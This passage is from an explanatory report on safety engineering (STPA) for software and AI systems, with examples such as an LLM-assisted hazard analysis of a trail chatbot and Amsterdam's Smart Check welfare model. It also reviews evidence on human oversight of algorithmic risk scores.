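Google has since adopted STPA for its own software, mainly to prevent outages. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google report that each analysis takes only weeks of engineering time and that their teams have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before any caused an outage. They also list privacy breaches among the losses that must never occur, so the work overlaps a little with social risk.

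A smaller analysis took an hour and a half. Developers had designed a program to add road closures to Google Maps. It would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. If the program failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, so it would never try again, and Maps could send drivers into a parade. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, the engineer who ran the analysis, says it found about three such gaps before anyone had built the system.

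Getting other engineers to do the same has been harder. Google began STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that only about half the registrants for the first three-day workshop came. Most of those who attended enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. The company has not given up. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to safety engineering for software.

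These accounts come from people who promote STPA inside Google, and they don't compare outage rates between teams that use it and teams that don't. They do show that a large software company has the resources to use the method.

It is less clear how many developers of the most capable AI models use anything similar. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that a company without a structured method assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat and compare the results with the hazards its current techniques have found. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

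### From 20 stakeholders to 1,159 hazards

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) set out to make STPA usable by teams without a safety engineer. They deliberately chose an everyday product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, modelled on an AllTrails assistant inside ChatGPT. A user might ask for a dog-friendly trail nearby, and the chatbot would fetch data from AllTrails and write an answer. As far as the researchers knew, its only safeguards were the developers' written instructions and any already built into ChatGPT.

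They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate long lists at each step, and did the selecting and editing themselves.

| Step | Result | On average |
|---|---|---|
| List who has a stake | 20 stakeholders | |
| List what each could lose | 145 losses | 7 per stakeholder |
| List states that could lead to each loss | 1,159 hazards | 8 per loss |
| Merge similar hazards | 50 hazards | 23 originals in each |
| Suggest controls | 10 to 15 per hazard | |
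| Choose hazards to take further | 3 hazards | |

The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, or under a fifth of a cent per hazard.

The stakeholders included local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, as well as users and developers. By considering all these groups, the researchers found hazards they say they would otherwise have missed, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. A popular chatbot could send hundreds of walkers along a path through a nesting site. Each walker would be happy with the answer, so user ratings would not reveal the damage.

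Other entries are much weaker. The hazard "system does not support user customization" leads to the loss "lack of personalization", which nearly restates it. Another hazard is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance and user feedback. By Leveson and Thomas's standard, that is a missing control, and the hazard would be that users keep getting wrong information without anyone at the company knowing. The wording matters because adding a dashboard would eliminate the hazard as written, even if nobody looked at the dashboard.

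### A dashboard that nobody had to check

The researchers did run into that problem. The three hazards they took further were poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. For the dashboard, the analysis went roughly like this:

1. GPT-4o suggested controls, including a dashboard that combines data from the chatbot and from outside services, with automatic alerts to administrators.
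2. The researchers chose and adapted some of the suggestions and drew a control structure with several layers of monitoring. In it, data scientists can change the version of the language model or rewrite its instructions.
3. They examined how that action could be unsafe. The data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the new version and do not check how it works with the trail service. They might also act too late, because they have more data than they can make sense of.
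4. The review exposed a flaw in the monitoring. Nothing in the design ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after too many notifications.

The researchers responded with automatic alerts, a process for tracking and eliminating false alerts, and a named person who checks in with the operator every month. GPT-4o had already suggested alerts in the first step, and the second pass added people with a duty to respond to them.

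Experienced engineers make the same mistake. In 2021 a Google program that adjusts computing quotas received wrong data and scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with far less than it needed. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene. According to the USENIX article, nobody received notice of the pending cut, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. Holthaus describes what seems to be the same case and says that indicators of the coming change existed for 30 days but no engineer was monitoring them.

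The trail chatbot's revised design is still fairly weak, because it relies on people's attention. If the operator stops looking the day after a monthly check-in, four weeks could pass before anyone notices. A stronger control would automatically restore the previous model version whenever the share of closed trails among the chatbot's recommendations passes a set limit.

### Choosing among the hazards

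When hazards take almost no effort to generate, the analysis is limited by the judgement available to sort them. Reading 1,159 hazards at two minutes each takes nearly 39 hours. The 50 merged hazards, with 10 to 15 suggested controls each, would leave 500 to 750 controls to assess. Later steps can multiply the work again. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

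Hong and colleagues write that their own analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support. They also warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis.

Merging entries shortens the list but can hide a serious hazard. One of the 50 entries reads "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". The first hazard could lead to trampled plants, and the second to a hiker's death in a thunderstorm. They share a single entry, while the missing dashboard has one to itself, and the researchers did not analyse the shared entry further. They were illustrating a method, so this does not mean they thought the storm unimportant. A company that made the same choice would have a well-monitored chatbot that could still send someone up a mountain in bad weather. As a control,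 the software could check every trail against current closures and weather warnings, and remove any affected trail before the user sees the answer.

Klein's team at Google also has more scenarios than it can fix at once. It considers how many ways each scenario can come about and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. It avoids ranking scenarios by probability, which is hard to estimate without many past cases. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says that prioritising in this way departs from the original approach, which was meant for things like nuclear plants and so requires engineers to solve every problem.

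Losses from social harm often differ in kind, which makes doing the cheap fixes first less reasonable than when the losses are similar. A grave scenario with one cause and an expensive remedy would stay at the bottom of the list. A team could avoid this by grouping the losses by severity before generating any hazards and never merging hazards from different groups. Sorting 145 losses at half a minute each takes little more than an hour. People will disagree about some of them, as they do about welfare decisions, but they will have 145 items to discuss instead of 1,159.

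The trail study is a position paper with a single example, which the authors analysed themselves. It had no comparison group, such as a team doing the same analysis by hand, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o found more than people would have, or what it missed.

### How accurate model-written analyses are

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several results from other researchers who have checked what models write. In a 2023 test by Diemert and Weber, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the same test as finding fewer than half the outputs correct. In a 2024 study of STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT produced.

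Models did worse at HAZOP, one of the older methods. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios made sense. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures, so a team that also uses a model to list controls may need to ask it specifically for design changes.

The best scores come from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o an aircraft braking example from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. The second figure is too high because the prompt also contained hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems. The raters marked all 22 scenarios about those hazards correct and useful, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. Only 27 of the 50 scenarios,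 or 54%, were useful for analysing the aircraft's brakes. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have seen the handbook during training.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini run STPA without human help. Neither model applied systems thinking. Both also failed to build on their own earlier answers, a serious fault because each step of STPA depends on the one before. In another trial, on a car's emergency brake and an electricity system, ChatGPT was also unreliable alone, but the results suggested that a carefully designed combination of person and model might outperform human experts.

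Most of these tests used models that are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. A bigger limitation is that the scores cover only what a model wrote, so a list of ten correct hazards gets full marks even if it omits one that later causes a death. Researchers could measure omissions by comparing a model's list with later incidents, as the English hospital study did for its two human teams.

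### Whether the analyst or the model goes first

A model's list of hazards may also change what reviewers notice. Siddique argues that reviewers use the list to decide what counts as a hazard, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt their own findings when these are not on it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may then cut the time for review.

Siddique turns this into a calculation with illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. An unhurried analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the model finds 65%. When the model goes first, the reviewer's ability to find what it missed shrinks to

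0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

of its normal level. The three factors represent the narrower view, the share of time left for searching, and the share of the reviewer's own findings that survive self-doubt. The reviewer then finds about 14% of the missing hazards (0.168 × 0.85), which raises the total from 65% to 70%. If the analyst goes first and the model looks for gaps afterwards, the total is 90%.

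With only 60% of the time, Siddique assumes that the analyst's own ability falls from 85% to 51%. The table applies that cut to every arrangement:

| Arrangement | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85% | 51% |
| Model first, then analyst | 70% | 68% |
| Analyst first, then model | 90% | 67% |

Siddique concludes from comparing the 68% with the 85% and the 90% that letting the model go first is likely to make most analyses worse today, but only the 68% includes the time cut. Under equal time pressure, the order makes almost no difference, and both arrangements beat the hurried analyst alone. On these assumptions, having the analyst write first is worthwhile only if the company also protects the analyst's time. That order also fits the advice that human analysts should work alone first.

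An experiment could replace the assumptions with data. Three groups of safety engineers would analyse the same system. One group would receive the model's list before its analysis, one would receive it afterwards, and one would not receive it. The researchers would count the hazards that each group found.

### Running STPA on the analysis tool

The program that produces the analysis can also cause harm if engineers trust a bad result. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) proposes running STPA on the tool itself. The tool's controllers include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer in charge. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while the checks still show errors. Another is that someone tampers with the description of the system to steer the analysis.

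The researchers used such hazards to derive eight principles for governing the tool, such as recording every call to the model. Another 21 principles govern how the model writes an analysis. For instance, it must not invent safety standards, and an engineer must be able to test each safety requirement. Some of the rules are also in the program's code. For every control action, the program creates four empty slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a category, though it can still fill a slot badly or leave a controller out of the diagram.

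The researchers tested the 21 writing principles on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as made-up citations or overconfident conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 without the principles to 1.85 with them. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The principles forbid many of the mistakes the requests were meant to provoke, so the result mostly shows that the model follows specific instructions and does not show that it finds more real hazards.

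Given the same description of the tool and the same settings, two OpenAI models each listed 48 unsafe control actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. Tetteh and colleagues treat the longer list as more thorough, but some of the extra 200 entries may be trivial or wrong. They also report that stronger principles seemed at first to make the tool uncover more hazards in itself, but that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

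No practising safety engineer has independently scored the tool's analyses, and the researchers call this the most important check still missing. Until one does, a company that buys such a tool could run a small test by having it analyse an older product whose failures the company already knows.

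## Three kinds of control tested on real outcomes

Hazard analysts usually stop once they have a list of controls. Much of the evidence on whether such controls work comes from people who made the kinds of change a formal hazard analysis recommends without ever running one. Researchers changed the objective of a health score, Amsterdam corrected the data behind a welfare model, and child-protection staff in Pennsylvania could overrule a risk score. In each case somebody measured an effect, but the measurements often did not cover what happened to people afterwards.

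### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software that scores patients to help pick who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score, the same one that Jatho and colleagues compared with the opioid score. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

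Cost is a poor proxy for illness in people who struggle to get care. A man with diabetes and heart disease who can't take time off work to see a doctor costs the health system little until he collapses. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, the top 3% of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

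The researchers simulated selection without this bias by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so the bias had cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half.

The 46.5% is for an ideal ranking, and changing the prediction target achieved less. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% with cost as the target and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions.

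The best-known result, an 84% reduction in bias, came from the company that made the score. It repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. The researchers and the company then kept the data and inputs but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

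The 84% measures how much illness the score missed in stored records. The study did not follow patients who received help because of the new target, so it cannot show whether any of them lived longer or spent less time in hospital. The measure also counts only conditions that a doctor has recorded. A woman with undiagnosed high blood pressure looks healthy in the data, and people with poor access to care are the most likely to go undiagnosed. The remaining gap is therefore probably larger than 7,758.

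Choosing patients more fairly helps only if the extra care works. In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients with very high hospital use in Camden, New Jersey, to a care programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of those receiving usual care. The programme chose its patients differently from the hospital in the 2019 study, so the result may not apply there. But it suggests that researchers should not count a place on a programme as an improvement in health.

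Changing the objective is still a strong control by the standards of safety engineering, because it removes a cause of the hazard and doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Doctors at the hospital also had a say in who joined the programme, which is a weaker control. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a model with a better target would have.

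### Amsterdam's attempt to correct the data

Amsterdam tried its correction on actual benefit applicants. When a resident applies for social assistance, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to an investigator, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). This is a republished article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

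In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. It also used a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to a score.

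For legal reasons, Lighthouse Reports could not see individual applicants' data, so its reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the arrangement gave outsiders an unusually close view of a public model.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. City staff re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

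Whether a model is fair depends on which error rate one compares. Lighthouse's percentages for the original model give these figures per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Sound applications | 530 | 403 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance that the model flags a sound application | 25.9% | 43.9% |

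The model is much more likely to flag a sound application from someone without Dutch citizenship than from a Dutch applicant, but its flags are wrong more often for Dutch applicants, so either group could complain. The city chose to equalise the second row, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

Even complete success on that measure would leave a gap. If the model wrongly flagged 150 people per 1,000 in each group, it would flag 28% of the sound applications from Dutch citizens (150 / 530) and 37% of those from others (150 / 403), because the groups differ in the share of applications the city judged to need investigation. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps, but no imperfect model can close all of them while the groups differ in this way. Lighthouse overstates this limit when it writes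 that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

### How reweighting works

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which means letting some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, a city has 100 old files on Western applicants, of which 40 needed investigation, and 100 on non-Western applicants, of which 60 did. A common recipe gives each file a weight that makes the two groups look the same:

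| Old files | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, sound | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, sound | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

A model trained on the weighted files should be less likely to flag people for a feature merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. Afterwards, the shares of wrongly flagged people were almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

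However, reweighting increased the model's bias against parents who cared for children full-time. They were already more likely than others to have a sound application flagged. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could pass a test for bias by migration background and still treat migrant women unfairly.

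Later research supports the general concern. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports simulations in which reweighting did the most harm to small groups where the predicted outcome is more common. This harm did not show up in overall accuracy or in measures of equality between groups, so the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting. According to the paper, the technique may work well when both groups should receive positive predictions equally often and there is evidence that a model favours one over the other. Amsterdam could not know whether the first condition held, because its only evidence was its own caseworkers' judgement.

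### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on incoming applications. The pilot ran from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, and from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Caseworkers had previously flagged around 7% of beneficiaries.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Lighthouse also found that investigations had increased, but the chance that one would uncover a real problem had barely changed.

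The city's account is more favorable. Its research site reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may be based on different counts, since an employee checked each flag before an investigation began. They are also hard to reconcile because the sources describe the design differently. According to the published article, a caseworker reviewed the same applications in parallel, but according to Lighthouse's description of its methods, the model completely replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

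"Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the gap in wrongful flags between women and men. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Lighthouse describes the gap between Dutch and other applicants as substantial, so chance may explain less of that gap.

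Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months for testing and refinement. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed roughly 5,600 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size between women and men. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to about 5,400, so the request was statistically reasonable. However, every change to the model would have restarted the count, and some people in the sample would have faced needless investigations.

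Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had already recommended in March 2022 that the project stop. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables the council had objected to, such as age, but continued the project.

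### Why the correction failed in use

One reason is that the old files did not resemble the new applications. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, because the city had built the data from people it had already found suspicious. The share is far lower among ordinary applicants. As with the opioid score, this means a larger share of the flags will be wrong even if the model is as good as before. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

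Nobody has established what caused that reversal. One possible cause is how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Suppose they used to investigate migrants whose papers were incomplete, but Dutch applicants only when a bank statement contradicted the form. The files would then contain few Dutch applicants who had incomplete papers and had done nothing wrong. A model trained on those files could look fair in every test on similar files, then wrongly flag many such people when they applied. Reweighting cannot fix this, because it changes how much each file counts but does not add the missing ones.

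Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. Reweighting would hide that pattern in the totals, but the wrongly labelled files would stay in the data.

Random checks would help with the missing cases. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council that appears to date from mid-2024, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects welfare enforcement. A random sample includes people whom neither a caseworker nor a model would have picked, so it gives the city a much less distorted picture of how often each group makes mistakes. The checks still burden people who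 have done nothing wrong, but those people are chosen at random.

They would also be useful without any model. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who the city's own analysis found wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process.

### Staff who can overrule a score

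Amsterdam combined reweighting with human review. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's good advice because they have seen it fail.

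*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes two errors that reviewers make. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, they act on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer who looks only at flagged cases can prevent some commission errors but cannot help a person the system failed to flag.

Some of the most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. For a time, a technical fault caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so staff saw wrong scores without knowing it. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used this accident as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), comparing the scores staff saw with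 those the tool should have produced.

Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could look up the family's history themselves, which probably explains much of their success. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured agreement with the tool but did not establish whether the children were safer. A careful person could also detect this fault because a correct record contradicted it. If the tool had been trained on the wrong objective, as the health score was, staff would not have found the error in the family's file.

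Staff in the same county also seem to have reduced a racial gap. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions. The shares of Black and White children whose cases went forward differed by nine percentage points under the staff's actual decisions, but would have differed by 20 points if the tool alone had been followed. The researchers describe the effect on accuracy as more mixed.

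Judges have a weaker record when they overrule algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Judges can also add bias. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

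In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court showed judges a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

These court studies mostly evaluate a decision by whether released defendants miss a hearing or commit another crime. They leave out the effects of detention, such as losing a job or a home, on defendants who would have done neither.

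For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may take more care when their decisions affect real applicants.

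One study followed people for long enough to observe harm. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial in child protection, where staff made some screening decisions with a risk score and others without one. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see the score. Staff did not achieve this simply by following the score, which suggests that it helped them use other information better. The trial supports giving a score to skilled staff, but it doesn't show how well they would correct a score that was systematically unfair.

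### What a reviewer can see

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had different information. Staff in Allegheny County could compare a score with the family's records. A recruiter who receives biased advice about one candidate may find nothing wrong with it, because either choosing or rejecting that candidate could be reasonable and the bias is visible only across many decisions.

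Checking more flagged cases does not necessarily reveal a model's bias. Amsterdam's original model was far more likely to flag a sound application from someone without Dutch citizenship than one from a Dutch citizen. An employee who reviewed only the flagged applications might reasonably have concluded the opposite, because 40% of the flags on Dutch citizens were wrong, compared with 33% of those on other applicants. To find the bias, she would also have needed figures on the applications that were not flagged.

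Individual reviewers are therefore better suited to catching errors in a single file, and a city needs someone else to compare error rates between groups. Reviewers also need records of their own to consult, enough time to read them, and permission to disagree without writing a long justification. This also applies to the police reviews required in Detroit, because a second examiner who sees only the same blurry image has little to add.

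Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting blame to the employee who failed to stop it. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before deployment.

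Staff in Allegheny County corrected some mistakes, which counts against the strongest version of the first claim. But the county's results fit Green's proposal well, because nobody could have known without measuring that these staff would succeed where most of the bail judges failed.

Such measurements need a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Amsterdam counted a flag as wrong when its employees decided that the application needed no investigation. An employee who trusted the model too much would have agreed with its wrong flags, and the city would have counted those flags as correct. A second employee who assessed some of the same applications without seeing the flags could have revealed these errors.

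## Why it is hard to show that a control reduced harm

Amsterdam's corrected welfare model did well in the city's own tests and then failed on real applicants. When someone reports that a safety measure works, they may mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest:

1. The analysis found a real hazard.
2. Someone built the control.
3. The control works as specified.
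4. Fewer people come to harm.

A city might forbid police to hold a lineup until evidence independent of a face recognition match points to the suspect. Evaluating this rule requires evidence for four separate claims. Case files can show whether the hazard is real, that is, whether honest witnesses pick lookalikes whom the software has found. The police manual shows whether the city has adopted the rule, and an audit of lineups shows whether officers follow it. A count of wrongful arrests can show whether the rule reduced harm. That count might stay the same even if officers follow the rule, for instance because detectives start to treat an anonymous tip as independent evidence.

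### How far the published analyses got

| System analysed | Evidence that the hazards are real | Where the work ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid risk score | Earlier research on similar scores | General recommendations |
| Face recognition | Known wrongful arrests that resemble a scenario | Unsafe control actions |
| Image generator | Comparison with published research | Suggested controls |
| Sepsis alarm and insulin algorithm | The judgement of people who knew the projects | Loss scenarios |
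| Avola | The city's internal assessment | Loss scenarios |
| Hiring at two organisations | Staff thought most of the hazards realistic | Proposed controls, discussed with staff |
| Trail chatbot | The researchers' own judgement | A design on paper |

None of these studies reports that anyone built a control because of its analysis, so none could measure a fall in harm. Broccia and colleagues want researchers to implement their proposed hiring changes and track the results over time. They rate their method at level 5 on a technology readiness scale, which means that analysts can use it on real organisations' processes, but the rating does not assess the controls.

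Even the first claim has fairly weak support. A director who calls a hazard realistic may never have seen it happen. Broccia and colleagues add that the analysts had helped develop the method, which may have biased them towards findings that supported it.

The controls with measured effects came from people who had not done a formal hazard analysis. Among the studies of these controls, only the child-protection trial counted injuries to the people the control was meant to protect.

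### Harms that only a proxy can measure

No one records humiliations the way hospitals record injuries. Researchers therefore have to measure such harms indirectly, often with measures that are only loosely related to what the affected people experience.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

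One recommendation is to separate measures of hazards from measures of the harm people experience. For example, the HONEST measure gives the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words. A high share means that users are likely to encounter offensive text, which is a hazard. It does not measure whether anyone felt degraded, which only the users can report.

Only 213 of the measures, or 27%, came with a criterion for interpreting the result. Without one, a developer whose model gives offensive completions 3% of the time cannot tell whether that rate is acceptable. Most of the criteria concerned fairness, such as the rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

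The review may make the evidence look scarcer than it is. It covers computing papers collected up to February 2024, so it would have missed many trials in medicine and economics, which are more likely to follow people afterwards.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow from the social sciences, which have been measuring disputed ideas such as democracy for over fifty years. Their framework has four levels, and they say that it also suits other machine learning systems. In an invented example, a city wants to know whether its home visits humiliate welfare applicants:

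- The broad concept is everything people mean by humiliation.
- The explicit definition is that an applicant felt treated as a cheat, or had to reveal something private that had no bearing on the claim.
- The instrument is a set of three questions that someone outside the welfare office asks by phone a week after the visit.
- The measurement is the share of applicants who answer yes to at least one question.

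Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument so that people without technical training can help debate what to measure. For instance, a claimant could say that the worst part was the neighbours watching, which the city's definition leaves out.

They also list seven kinds of evidence for judging whether a measurement is valid. For the home visits, the checks might be:

| Kind of validity | Possible check |
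|---|---|
| Face | Do claimants and caseworkers think the questions look reasonable? |
| Content | Do the questions cover every part of the definition? |
| Convergent | Do the answers agree with long interviews with the same people? |
| Discriminant | Do the answers separate humiliation from anger about a refusal? |
| Predictive | Are people who answered yes less likely to apply again when they need help? |
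| Hypothesis | Do searches of a bedroom score worse than a short talk at the door? |
| Consequential | What would investigators do if the city judged them by the score? |

The discriminant check is especially important for judging a control. Suppose the city tries to make its visits less humiliating in the same month that it starts approving more claims. If the survey partly measures anger about refusals, the score will improve even if the visits are as humiliating as before.

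According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), social scientists judge validity by whether an instrument captures the idea it is meant to measure, while computer scientists often judge it by whether a model meets a metric chosen in advance. Meeting the metric supports the claim that a control works as specified, but to show that people are better off, researchers also need to show that the metric captures what it is meant to measure.

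Developers often find the available measurement instruments unusable. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), an interview study about demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of groups, every participant had decided against using at least one instrument. Their reasons included doubts about validity and a poor fit with the harm they had in mind. Some also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. That makes sense when time is short, but it skews the evidence towards harms that developers already know how to reduce.

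### Other reasons the numbers move

Evaluators can misjudge a control's effect even with a valid measure. They can't observe what would have happened without the control, so they often compare the years before and after it was introduced. Overdose deaths rose after states adopted opioid monitoring laws because something else was pushing deaths up, but the laws probably kept the increase smaller than it would have been.

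The comparison can also make a control look more effective than it is, because cities tend to act after a bad year. Suppose 100 cities each average one wrongful arrest a year, and only chance makes one city's year worse than another's. In a typical year, about eight of them will have three or more. If those eight then adopt a control that does nothing, their average will still fall from 3.3 arrests in the bad year to one in the next, and the control will seem to have prevented 70% of wrongful arrests.

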